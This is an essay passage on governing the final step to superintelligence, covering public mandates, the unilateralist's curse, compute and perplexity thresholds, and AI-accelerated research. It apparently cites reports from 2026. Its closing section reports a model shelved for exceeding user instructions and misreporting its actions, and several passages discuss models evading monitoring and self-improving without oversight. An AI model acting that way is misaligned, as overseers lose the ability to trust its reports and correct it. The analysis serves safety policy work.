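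Yudkowsky suspected that AI researchers could vividly imagine a rival beating them, but not their own mistake killing six billion people. He decided that the only thing that could have saved him, when he knew so little, was a rule not to proceed until he knew it was safe.

In the discussion of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, argued that anyone who works out safety first is unlikely to build the first powerful AI. Another reader answered that there is no point in getting there faster unless you know your plan leads somewhere good. Yudkowsky complained in the same discussion that other builders wanted to go ahead without understanding even the basic problems he had identified, arguing that somebody else would otherwise build it first.

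Legg was probably right about the race, but his point supports the careful builder only if her care greatly reduces the risk. A 10% risk is much better than a 30% risk when those are the only choices. But if nobody yet understands how to control a superintelligence, the two figures might be more like 80% and 90%, and the careful builder would be only slightly less likely than her rival to kill everyone. Carlsmith was more hopeful, but he agreed that no company could reduce the risk to a level that a prudent civilisation would accept.

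### Hibbard's case for public control

The demand for a public mandate is nearly as old as the careful-builder argument. In May 2003, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, criticised the Singularity Institute for leaving politics out of its plans. The institute had written that any regulations Congress passed would probably be "completely unworkable". It also thought they were unnecessary, because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were most likely to make AI safe. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) replied that history shows how dangerous it is to trust the good intentions of individuals.

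Hibbard's main argument was that the researchers would not be in charge. He expected the most dangerous AIs to run on computers costing five billion dollars, which only companies and governments could afford. Companies would design these AIs to seek profit, and governments to seek political and military power. A well-meaning researcher could not prevent this, because rich organisations would hire her, buy her work or read it for free, and a government might seize it. He therefore wanted a strong public movement and an agency to monitor AI development, much as governments already regulate cars, household chemicals and pollution.

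Yudkowsky replied the next day that there was nothing to fight over. He thought anyone who knew how to give an AI any values at all could give it values that fairly represented humanity, and would understand too much to use that skill for something as petty as profit. People without the skill who argued about the machine's values were "fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He also rejected what he took to be two of Hibbard's assumptions, that AI would improve gradually, with no decisive first machine, and that officials could tell from a design whether it was safe. He added that if an AI could not rapidly improve itself, he might be willing to treat it as ordinary politics.

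Hibbard was right that large companies would build the most powerful AIs. These companies own the AIs, and their staff cannot simply decide what to do with them. Yudkowsky was right that choosing an AI's values is very hard, so an official cannot determine them by inspecting its design. But public control does not require that ability. A company that cannot tell what values its AI will have still decides whether to start the final run, and a legislature can forbid it to start without permission.

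Later that month, Hibbard (2003) compared regulating AI with banning it and with leaving it alone in a second message, *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He thought a ban would fail because people would want the benefits and some would build outlaw machines. Without regulation, he thought unsafe AI was almost certain. He answered the objection that officials are too stupid to understand AI by saying that government employees had worked on the Manhattan Project and that designers would have to convince the regulators. He thought regulation would do more harm than good until machines began to show real intelligence, which he believed was decades off. He admitted that even then it could not guarantee safety.

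### Eight billion people's consent

A public mandate is meant to do for humanity what informed consent does for a patient. Häggström doubts that the medical idea can be extended to all of humanity. He finds the closest comparison in geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate, which would also affect nearly everyone.

He draws on a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A veto for every affected person would amount to a ban, as Häggström conceded in his reply to Bostrom. Even if only one person in a million refused, a superintelligence project would face 8,000 vetoes. But Hansson thinks it is wrong to call an arrangement without a veto informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

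Häggström asks for democratic consent instead, and not all of his reasons depend on the risk of extinction. Even if superintelligence goes well, it will probably disrupt every part of the labour market and change every aspect of society, and he considers it unjust to do that to people without asking them. He wants elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters know the subject well. In August 2025 he thought neither condition held.

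But a majority vote does not amount to everyone's consent. If two of the three passengers in Häggström's taxi vote to jump the bridge, they still risk the third passenger's life against her will. Democracies often let majorities impose small risks on minorities, as when they set speed limits, but they rarely let a majority stake everyone's life. War comes closest, and governments usually defend it on the ground that Jonas accepted, that it prevents something worse. A vote to take such a gamble for the sake of a benefit would carry less moral weight.

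Carlsmith supports the right kind of global prohibition, but he had not signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* when a reader asked him about it. He had hesitated over its demand for strong public support because he wanted to work out what support, beyond ordinary democratic decisions, a technology should still need if scientists agreed it was safe. The internet, for example, was adopted without a referendum. Hibbard's critique suggests an answer. A superintelligence that obeyed its owners perfectly would be safe in the scientists' sense, but it would completely change who holds power, and those who stood to lose it would have good reason to want a say.

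In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2004), who was designing his own general AI system, considered how builders might win public support for a Transcension, his broader term for the Singularity. He noted that people would accept it more readily if they could go on living as they do now, but he doubted that anyone could guarantee this. Builders could lie and promise it anyway, try to persuade people that the risk was worth taking, or go ahead against most people's will. Goertzel chose persuasion because he valued free choice. He was optimistic because people have eventually embraced nearly every technology.

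Goertzel did not want one person or a tiny research team to decide, though he was also unsure about the American-style democratic process that Hibbard favoured. He preferred persuasion, but did not explain what the builders should do if people heard the arguments and still said no. The builders would have to accept that refusal for persuasion to count as asking for consent.

### What the public says it wants

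Häggström believes that a silent majority, at least in the West, wants to slow the race to superintelligence. He cites press reports about two YouGov polls. In September 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, and 63% of voters said regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence. In January 2025, it surveyed 2,344 British adults for the campaign group ControlAI, and 60% favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI, while 87% would support a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release.

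In the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults, 64% opposed developing superhuman AI for now. Some of them would never allow it, whatever scientists said, but others would wait for proof that it was safe and controllable and might later vote for the last step.

With samples this large, chance would move the results by only about three percentage points. The wording of the questions matters more. Most people would agree that a company should prove its product is safe, whatever the product. They might answer differently if the question mentioned that another country could build superintelligence first, or that superintelligence might cure their illness. All three sponsors also campaign for limits on AI.

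These polls are good evidence that builders have no mandate now, since large majorities in the United States and Britain wanted limits that the builders do not observe. They are much weaker evidence about who should be allowed to take the last step if it ever became safe. The two countries also have only about 5% of the world's people.

### The unilateralist's curse

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg gave a reason, which they called the unilateralist's curse, not to leave the decision to each builder, even if every builder means well. Suppose several groups could each take a step that would affect everyone, and all want what is best for humanity. Each group estimates whether the step is safe, and any of them may be wrong. Only one group needs to act, so the most optimistic group decides for everybody.

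Suppose the step is unsafe, and each of five groups independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge it correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one group takes the step is about 41%.

| Number of groups | Chance of disaster if each has a 10% chance of error | Chance of disaster if each has a 2% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
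| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 33% |

Twenty very careful groups are together more dangerous than one fairly careless group. This is a problem for anyone who founds a company because she distrusts the existing ones. If a sixth group with only a 2% chance of error joins the five, the total risk rises from 41% to 42%. If it replaces one of them, the risk falls to 36%. So a careful newcomer makes the world safer only if she pushes a rival out or makes the others more careful. Carlsmith hopes Anthropic will do the latter by setting good habits for the industry.

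If the five groups vote and act only when at least three agree, the chance of wrongly going ahead falls from 41% to slightly under 1%. Giving each group a veto would reduce it further, but if the step is safe and each group has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it unsafe, there is a 41% chance that at least one will block it. This is Hansson's problem on a small scale, and majority voting reduces that error to under 1% as well.

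The calculation assumes that the groups make mistakes independently. If all five relied on the same faulty safety test, they would be right or wrong together, so the chance that somebody acts would be 10%, and voting would not reduce it. Real AI companies hire from one another and use similar methods, so their mistakes are somewhere between independent and identical. A public body would therefore gain more from advisers who test the machine in different ways than from a larger number of advisers.

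Competition probably makes the curse worse. Each of the five groups faces a 34% chance that at least one of the other four will wrongly go ahead, and can treat this as a reason to go first and to lower its own standards of proof. Bostrom and his colleagues recommend nearly the opposite, that a group should suspect it has made a mistake if it alone thinks the step is safe.

### An excuse for every company

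Each of the five groups can also claim to be the most careful. Several of the leading AI companies began this way, out of distrust of an earlier one, and each new company gave the rest another rival to worry about. In 2019 Altman made a more fatalistic version of the argument when he said that "technology happens because it is possible". Häggström accepts that such thinking helps explain why the companies race, but denies that it excuses them. He compares it to always betraying the other player in a prisoner's dilemma.

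The careful-builder argument can justify at most one company at a time, the most careful one. A company that sincerely believed the argument would let outsiders judge which company that is. It would help a safer rival finish first, as OpenAI promised to do, though such promises are worth something only if companies keep them when it costs money. It would also support enforceable limits on every company, including itself. Its excuse for building is that others will build anyway, which would no longer be true if the limits worked. A company that lobbies against such limits helps create the danger it cites as its reason to continue.

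I think this makes the careful-builder argument a fallback at best. It may guide a company while nobody can stop its rivals, but it gives the company no right to keep the decision once the public can take it over. Carlsmith's essay is consistent with this. He thinks Anthropic should be ready to support efforts to prevent anyone from building superintelligence too soon, but doesn't think it has to shut down unilaterally in the meantime.

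### A state or a rule-breaker

If the public does take over, a government may end up taking the last step. Hibbard thought the United States might start its own project to build safe AI, at least as large as the Manhattan Project. Yet two weeks earlier he had warned that governments would design AI to serve their political and military power. Elected governments would face that temptation too, and an obedient superintelligence might let one stay in power without winning another election. Carlsmith would ideally keep any single government or international project out of this position too, but he was not sure this was feasible if anyone ever builds superintelligence.

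A national vote would also consult too few people. About 4% of the people whom an American launch would endanger are Americans.

The other danger is that only law-abiding builders would wait for a mandate. Hibbard replied that outlaws would be at a disadvantage because they would have to hide their computers, staff and network use, while lawful projects could draw on the resources of governments and large companies. Like controls on chips, this answer gets weaker as better methods reduce the number of chips needed for the last step.

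Hibbard called countries without regulation "a disturbing problem". He hoped that there would be fewer dictatorships by the time of the Singularity and that democracies would have learned to work together. This looks less likely now, with Chinese companies close behind the American ones. Häggström argues that an agreement does not depend on China becoming a democracy, because Chinese leaders are unlikely to want to destroy the world any more than American leaders do. Each side would still need a way to check that the other was keeping its word.

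Goertzel doubted that ordinary policing could control dangerous technologies, so he considered building an AI he called a "Singularity Steward". It would watch everyone and stop anybody from making a dangerous machine. It would allow further steps towards the Singularity only if it and the vast majority of human beings agreed. In extreme cases, it might alter the brains of rebellious AI researchers. Goertzel did not find the idea appealing, but he thought it might be the best option. He also thought that a small group of well-meaning people might have to build the steward. It would need to be significantly smarter than humans in at least some ways, so by building it the group might take the last step before anyone had voted.

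## Whether the last step can be recognised in advance

A public vote or a stricter standard can apply to the last step alone only if people know when they are about to take it. If Goertzel's small group could take that step before anyone had voted, it could also take it without noticing. Vinge's researchers did not know they were about to take it; they thought they were tweaking parameters.

### Kurzweil's small steps

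The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the idea of the Singularity, argued against Joy's call for relinquishment in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He thought that dangerous technologies arrive through many small advances, each harmless by itself. Engineers in many industries make parts slightly smaller every year, for ordinary customers and good reasons, until somebody can build a machine that copies itself, even though no single advance looked like the one to forbid.

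Suppose a regulator lets companies release any AI model that is at most 5% more capable than the last one. Even if every release obeys the rule, the fifteenth can be more than twice as capable as the original model (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08), and the forty-eighth more than ten times as capable.

A fixed ceiling would avoid this problem, because it would not move up with each release. Speed limits save lives even though the danger of driving rises gradually with speed. But drivers have speedometers, and governments know from past crashes which speeds are deadly. AI developers have no comparable measure. Their tests can usually show which of two models is better, but not how many times better, so even "5% more capable" has no clear meaning. Developers also have no past cases to learn from, because nobody has observed the level at which a model can escape human control.

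This uncertainty lowers any sensible ceiling on capability. Suppose models become uncontrollable at 200 on some scale, each new model scores up to 20 points more than the last, and tests can be wrong by 10 points. A company whose best model measures 170 may actually have one at 180, and its next could reach 200, so it should stop at 170, one model before the last step. If the dangerous level might be as low as 170, it should stop at 140.

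Kurzweil did not think that every attempt to draw a line was hopeless. He accepted "fine-grained" relinquishment, and gave the example of a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, against building machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. That guideline names a particular kind of object. Most proposals for AI name an amount of something instead:

| Marker | When a company learns the value | What can mislead it |
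|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Before training starts | Better methods get more ability from the same computing power |
| Perplexity, a score for predicting text | During the first stage of training | The model may learn a great deal in later stages |
| Speed-up of the company's own AI research | After staff have used the model for some time | Progress can speed up for other reasons |

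### Computing power and the draft treaty

In their draft treaty of November 2025, Scher and colleagues propose that signatory countries prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

Companies had already exceeded the draft treaty's upper limit on training compute when the draft appeared. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Neither is close to superintelligence. Under the treaty, people could keep using such models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

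Scher and colleagues set the limit this low partly because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and too high a limit could be fatal. Better methods also weaken any fixed limit. If the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, then after four years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that takes about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP today.

The treaty also aims to stop development well before superintelligence, at the point where AI could automate AI research. Scher and colleagues fear that AIs could then produce a superintelligence within months or a few years. Governments would have very little time to notice and agree on a response.

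Inspectors would enforce the limits by counting the chips used to train AI, which are easy to count even though AI itself "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). The treaty would ban keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, outside monitored buildings. If each chip manages 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, sixteen of them would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. A small group could therefore break the rules in secret, but only slowly.

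Counting chips would not reveal a better algorithm, so the treaty also restricts research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier. Governments would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. This restriction applies at an earlier stage of AI development than any other in the treaty, and it covers mathematicians who may never have trained a large model. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and would create some openings for authoritarian governments. They think it would work technically if countries adopted it now, but that advances in AI could make it less effective.

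A much higher limit would apply to fewer people, but it might miss the models that matter. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than that, many with far less. 机器之心's Chinese report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) explains that these included models that were the most capable in the world when they came out. A regulator who relied on such a limit to identify the last step could have missed several of the steps just before it.

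### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure in November 2026. A language model learns first by predicting the next piece of a text, called a token, over and over again. This stage is called pretraining. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen before. If it gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

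perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

Suppose a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, so on average its predictions are as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

Predicting text well takes more than grammar. A model that can predict the next line of a proof must have learned some mathematics. This is why OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", as Constantin reports.

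Pachocki wanted AI companies to adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman took up the idea and proposed that the limits loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They thought the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They wanted limits even on a well-behaved machine because something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

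This defines the threshold better than a fixed level of intelligence would, because a model becomes more dangerous when the people watching it can no longer follow what it does. But Altman and Brockman did not say what the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that did not.

OpenAI's published figures show how hard it would be to choose a number. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of text from the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the yearly fall in perplexity rose from about 2% to about 14%.

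Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that during the slow period, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same perplexity score, although almost three years separated them. Yet in those years OpenAI's models learned to reason through long problems and became far more useful. Someone who watched only perplexity would have missed most of this. Yudkowsky commented that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. If he is right, a company can know a model's perplexity exactly and still not know whether training that model would be the last step.

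### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published his company's scores and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The first is that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. The Chinese report 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

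Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat. A company could stay within the limit by changing how it trains a model so that the model's loss looks worse but the model is no weaker.

His third point is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more likely to produce models that act against their makers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. The limit could therefore make the next models more dangerous while their scores stayed the same.

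Kaplan proposed keeping perplexity and also tracking how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Pachocki had already mentioned other measurements, so they disagree mainly about how much weight perplexity should carry. But with more measures, conflicts between them are more likely. OpenAI's perplexity scores, for example, show a sharp change of pace that two broader indexes of ability do not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, hypothesises that this discrepancy arises because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

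Companies cannot yet compare their scores either. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), each company measures loss on its own data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. To enforce a common limit, someone would have to test every company's models on the same secret text.

The last step would have to be recognised before a model is released. Kaplan's charts include three models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic had not released, and 机器之心 reports that the November model is markedly more capable than anything the company sells. If making a superintelligence is the same as releasing it, as Vinge believed, a test done when the model goes on sale would come too late.

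### AI that speeds up AI research

Some AI companies also set thresholds for how much their models contribute to AI research. These thresholds seem to track what people fear more closely, since automated research would turn many slow steps into a few fast ones. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

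Anthropic has an early warning threshold of this kind. METR reviewed the company's assessment of the models it had in mid-July 2026, using a private version of Anthropic's report and much other confidential data. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, concluding that it looks as if Anthropic has passed the point it calls "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

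This threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arrives, so crossing it would not have been the last step. But METR published its assessment in November, nearly four months after the date it covered, and even with unusual access could say only that a crossing was plausible. If the final threshold is equally unclear, a company could cross it and spend months arguing about whether it had.

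METR also spent eleven weeks estimating how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, using data on released and unreleased models and interviews with about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and that METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. On those figures, the models would have improved at about 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI's help.

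The estimate is uncertain. Depending on how METR analysed the tests, the new pace was between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old one, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check that evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations.

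Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

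AI may have contributed to progress even if the rate stayed steady. If each advance is harder than the last, the rate would have fallen without extra help.

On 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). He used the term in its loose sense, to mean AI helping to build its successors. His statement may be compatible with the October finding, or things may have changed in the weeks between. But a regulator could hardly tell from such statements whether self-improvement had begun, when two from the same laboratory are this hard to reconcile.

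In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development greatly. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest had given only even odds of its arriving before 2029. The authors also put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research, so the forecast is only as reliable as estimates of that kind.

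### Other explanations for the acceleration

Some readers doubt that AI caused the acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed to a similar, earlier one. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best models began improving almost twice as fast in April 2024, about when companies started training them to reason with reinforcement learning. Nostalgebraist traced that change to OpenAI. Anthropic's pace doubled only in late 2025, and this may have been the same improvement arriving later. If AI assistance had caused a second doubling, the best models should now be improving four times as fast as they did before April 2024, and nostalgebraist saw no sign of that.

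METR partly agrees, because it thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It credits AI mainly with the more recent acceleration, and it has seen evidence its critics have not seen.

The sudden fall in OpenAI's perplexity may also have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research all at once. gw does not claim to know that this is right, only that other explanations have to be better than this one. More basically, the philosopher Toby Ord wonders whether the shape of the curve is an accident of measurement.

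Even if AI is speeding up research, each round of improvement might not make the next one faster. Suppose the first round takes a year. Observing that round wouldn't show whether later ones will be faster or slower. If each round takes 20% less time than the one before, all the later rounds, however many there are, fit into the next four years. If each takes 20% more time because the problems get harder, the fifth round alone takes about two years.

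In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he previously did, but he has become only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. A doubling of the pace of research rules out the view that researchers were already so short of computing power for experiments that extra help would be useless, but a shortage could still arise later.

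The tests may also become less useful just when people need them most. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

Builders could avoid some of these difficulties by watching what people do rather than how capable the models are. Kaplan wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". A company surely knows when it starts a run that designs and trains a successor with nobody in charge, even if it cannot say how capable the successor will be. It can forbid that run in advance without agreement about perplexity.

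But people can also withdraw from the work gradually. At Google DeepMind, people still had a hand in 88% of code changes. That figure could fall to 50% and then to 5%, with a sensible reason for each drop and no obvious moment when people stopped being in charge. An engineer might also keep approving every change after she has stopped understanding them. A rule about oversight would therefore have to require people to understand what they approve, which is much harder to check than whether they signed off.

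### Mirror bacteria

Biologists have recently identified a last step long before anyone could take it. Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each.

In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, published in *Science*, against making mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise many bacteria by the shape of their molecules, and viruses that kill bacteria depend on those shapes too. A mirror bacterium might escape both. It could then infect people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment with few natural enemies. The 38 authors included scientists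 who had worked towards mirror cells. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and recommended against making one unless compelling new evidence showed that it would be safe.

Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss the warning, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror organisms.

Scientists working on mirror bacteria could identify a last step more easily than AI researchers can. A mirror cell that grows and divides is a definite kind of object, just as the start of a pregnancy is a definite event in embryo editing. A chemist trying to make a better drug will not produce such a cell by accident. Scientists could also work out much of the danger from known chemistry. No company had spent billions of dollars on mirror bacteria or promised them to investors, so scientists lost little by giving them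 up.

"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" recommended acting before the last step. It asked funders to refuse any research whose *goal* was a mirror bacterium, but wanted work to continue on individual mirror molecules, which could make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. This test depends on what researchers are trying to make, not on how far they have got. Applied to AI, it would leave the video-game engineer alone and cover companies that have announced they are building superintelligence, even if nobody could say how close they were.

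Scientists still disagree about research that could help make both medicines and mirror life. The hardest case is the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes are the parts of a cell that build proteins, and a mirror version could make mirror proteins for medicines quickly and cheaply. It would also be one of the most difficult parts of a mirror cell to build. The biochemist Ting Zhu's laboratory in China has already made mirror enzymes that can produce some of a mirror ribosome's components. A chemist with no interest in mirror life could build the whole ribosome, and somebody who wanted to make a mirror bacterium could then use it.

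## Whether builders keep the obligations they accept

The biologists who turned away from mirror bacteria gave up work that nobody was paying them to do. An AI company that stopped before the last step would disappoint its investors and customers, and might then watch a rival take it instead. People who want the most careful builders to go first are counting on them to stay careful under that pressure. Scientists have faced smaller versions of this test since the 1940s, with mixed results.

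### The atomic scientists

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, joined the Manhattan Project in early 1944 because he feared Hitler would get the bomb first. When he learned late that year that Germany had given up its bomb project, he left. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left for reasons of conscience. In "Leaving the Bomb Project", a 1985 essay, Rotblat recalled that American intelligence officers had compiled a file accusing him of spying. He had also agreed to tell his colleagues that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland.

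Rotblat had asked other scientists why they stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work as they had calculated. These scientists thought the time to debate its use would come after the test. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers.

AI companies now defend their work much as the Manhattan Project physicists first did, by pointing to a more dangerous rival. Germany was out of the race by 1944, but work on the bomb continued. This was not simply hypocrisy, because most of the physicists did not know for certain that Germany had failed, and they were still at war with Japan. But it suggests that people who start a project for one reason easily find others when the first no longer applies.

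Some who stayed tried to influence how the government would use the bomb. In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, wrote a report asking the government to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations, before using it in war. They warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and ruin the trust needed for international control. Franck had joined the project on condition that he could put his views to the highest level of government. He took the report to Washington, failed to see the Secretary of War, and left it with an assistant. A few days later, four scientists who advised the government, including Oppenheimer, reported that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use.

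Leo Szilard had helped persuade President Roosevelt to take up atomic research in 1939. His petition of 17 July 1945, which 70 people in Chicago signed, asked President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan until the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities involved. The army held the petition until the beginning of August, and Truman never saw it.

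A poll of 150 Chicago scientists that month gives a fuller picture of what builders wanted:

| What the scientists favoured | Share |
|---|---|
| Using the bomb in whatever way the military thought most effective | 15% |
| A "military demonstration in Japan", then another chance to surrender | 46% |
| A demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers | 26% |
| No military use in this war | 13% |

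The poll's most popular answer could have meant either destroying a city or exploding a bomb over an empty bay. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago work, later added up the first three answers and wrote that 87% had voted for military use, at least if other means failed. Szilard could have combined the answers differently and found that 85% wanted some kind of warning first.

These scientists had accepted a responsibility they had no power to carry out, and Hibbard expected the same to happen to AI researchers. The heads of AI companies, however, can cancel a product or a training run themselves.

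### Asilomar

Molecular biologists also had that power in the 1970s. Paul Berg planned to insert DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but he postponed the experiment after colleagues worried that the bacterium might infect people. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. As far as anyone knows, all scientists complied, although no law required them to.

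In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most research on recombinant DNA. They matched the precautions to the risk, for example by using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, and they kept the most dangerous experiments off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines the next year and could refuse grants to anyone who ignored them. The risks turned out to be smaller than the scientists had feared, and the agency loosened its rules.

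Asilomar is the best evidence that researchers will stop when they say they will, but stopping was fairly easy. The full pause lasted less than a year, everybody knew which experiments it covered, and no company was yet selling products made by gene splicing. But Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the pause, and both of the method's inventors had signed the letter that called for the pause.

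### Models that companies held back

AI companies gave up more in 2026. In April Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to selected organisations that would use it to secure their own software. In June it released a safer version, a release its head of product management called "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). For about two months, Anthropic withheld a product from most of the customers who wanted it.

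OpenAI's clearest act of restraint came in September, when it cancelled the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, but its tests found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and give an inaccurate account of what it had done (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company had seen what it considered high levels of deception.

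A safety test is only useful if a company will act on a bad result, and in this case OpenAI did, even though the product was nearly finished. It probably gave up little by doing so, since GPT-6 Astra had come out that same month and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in November.

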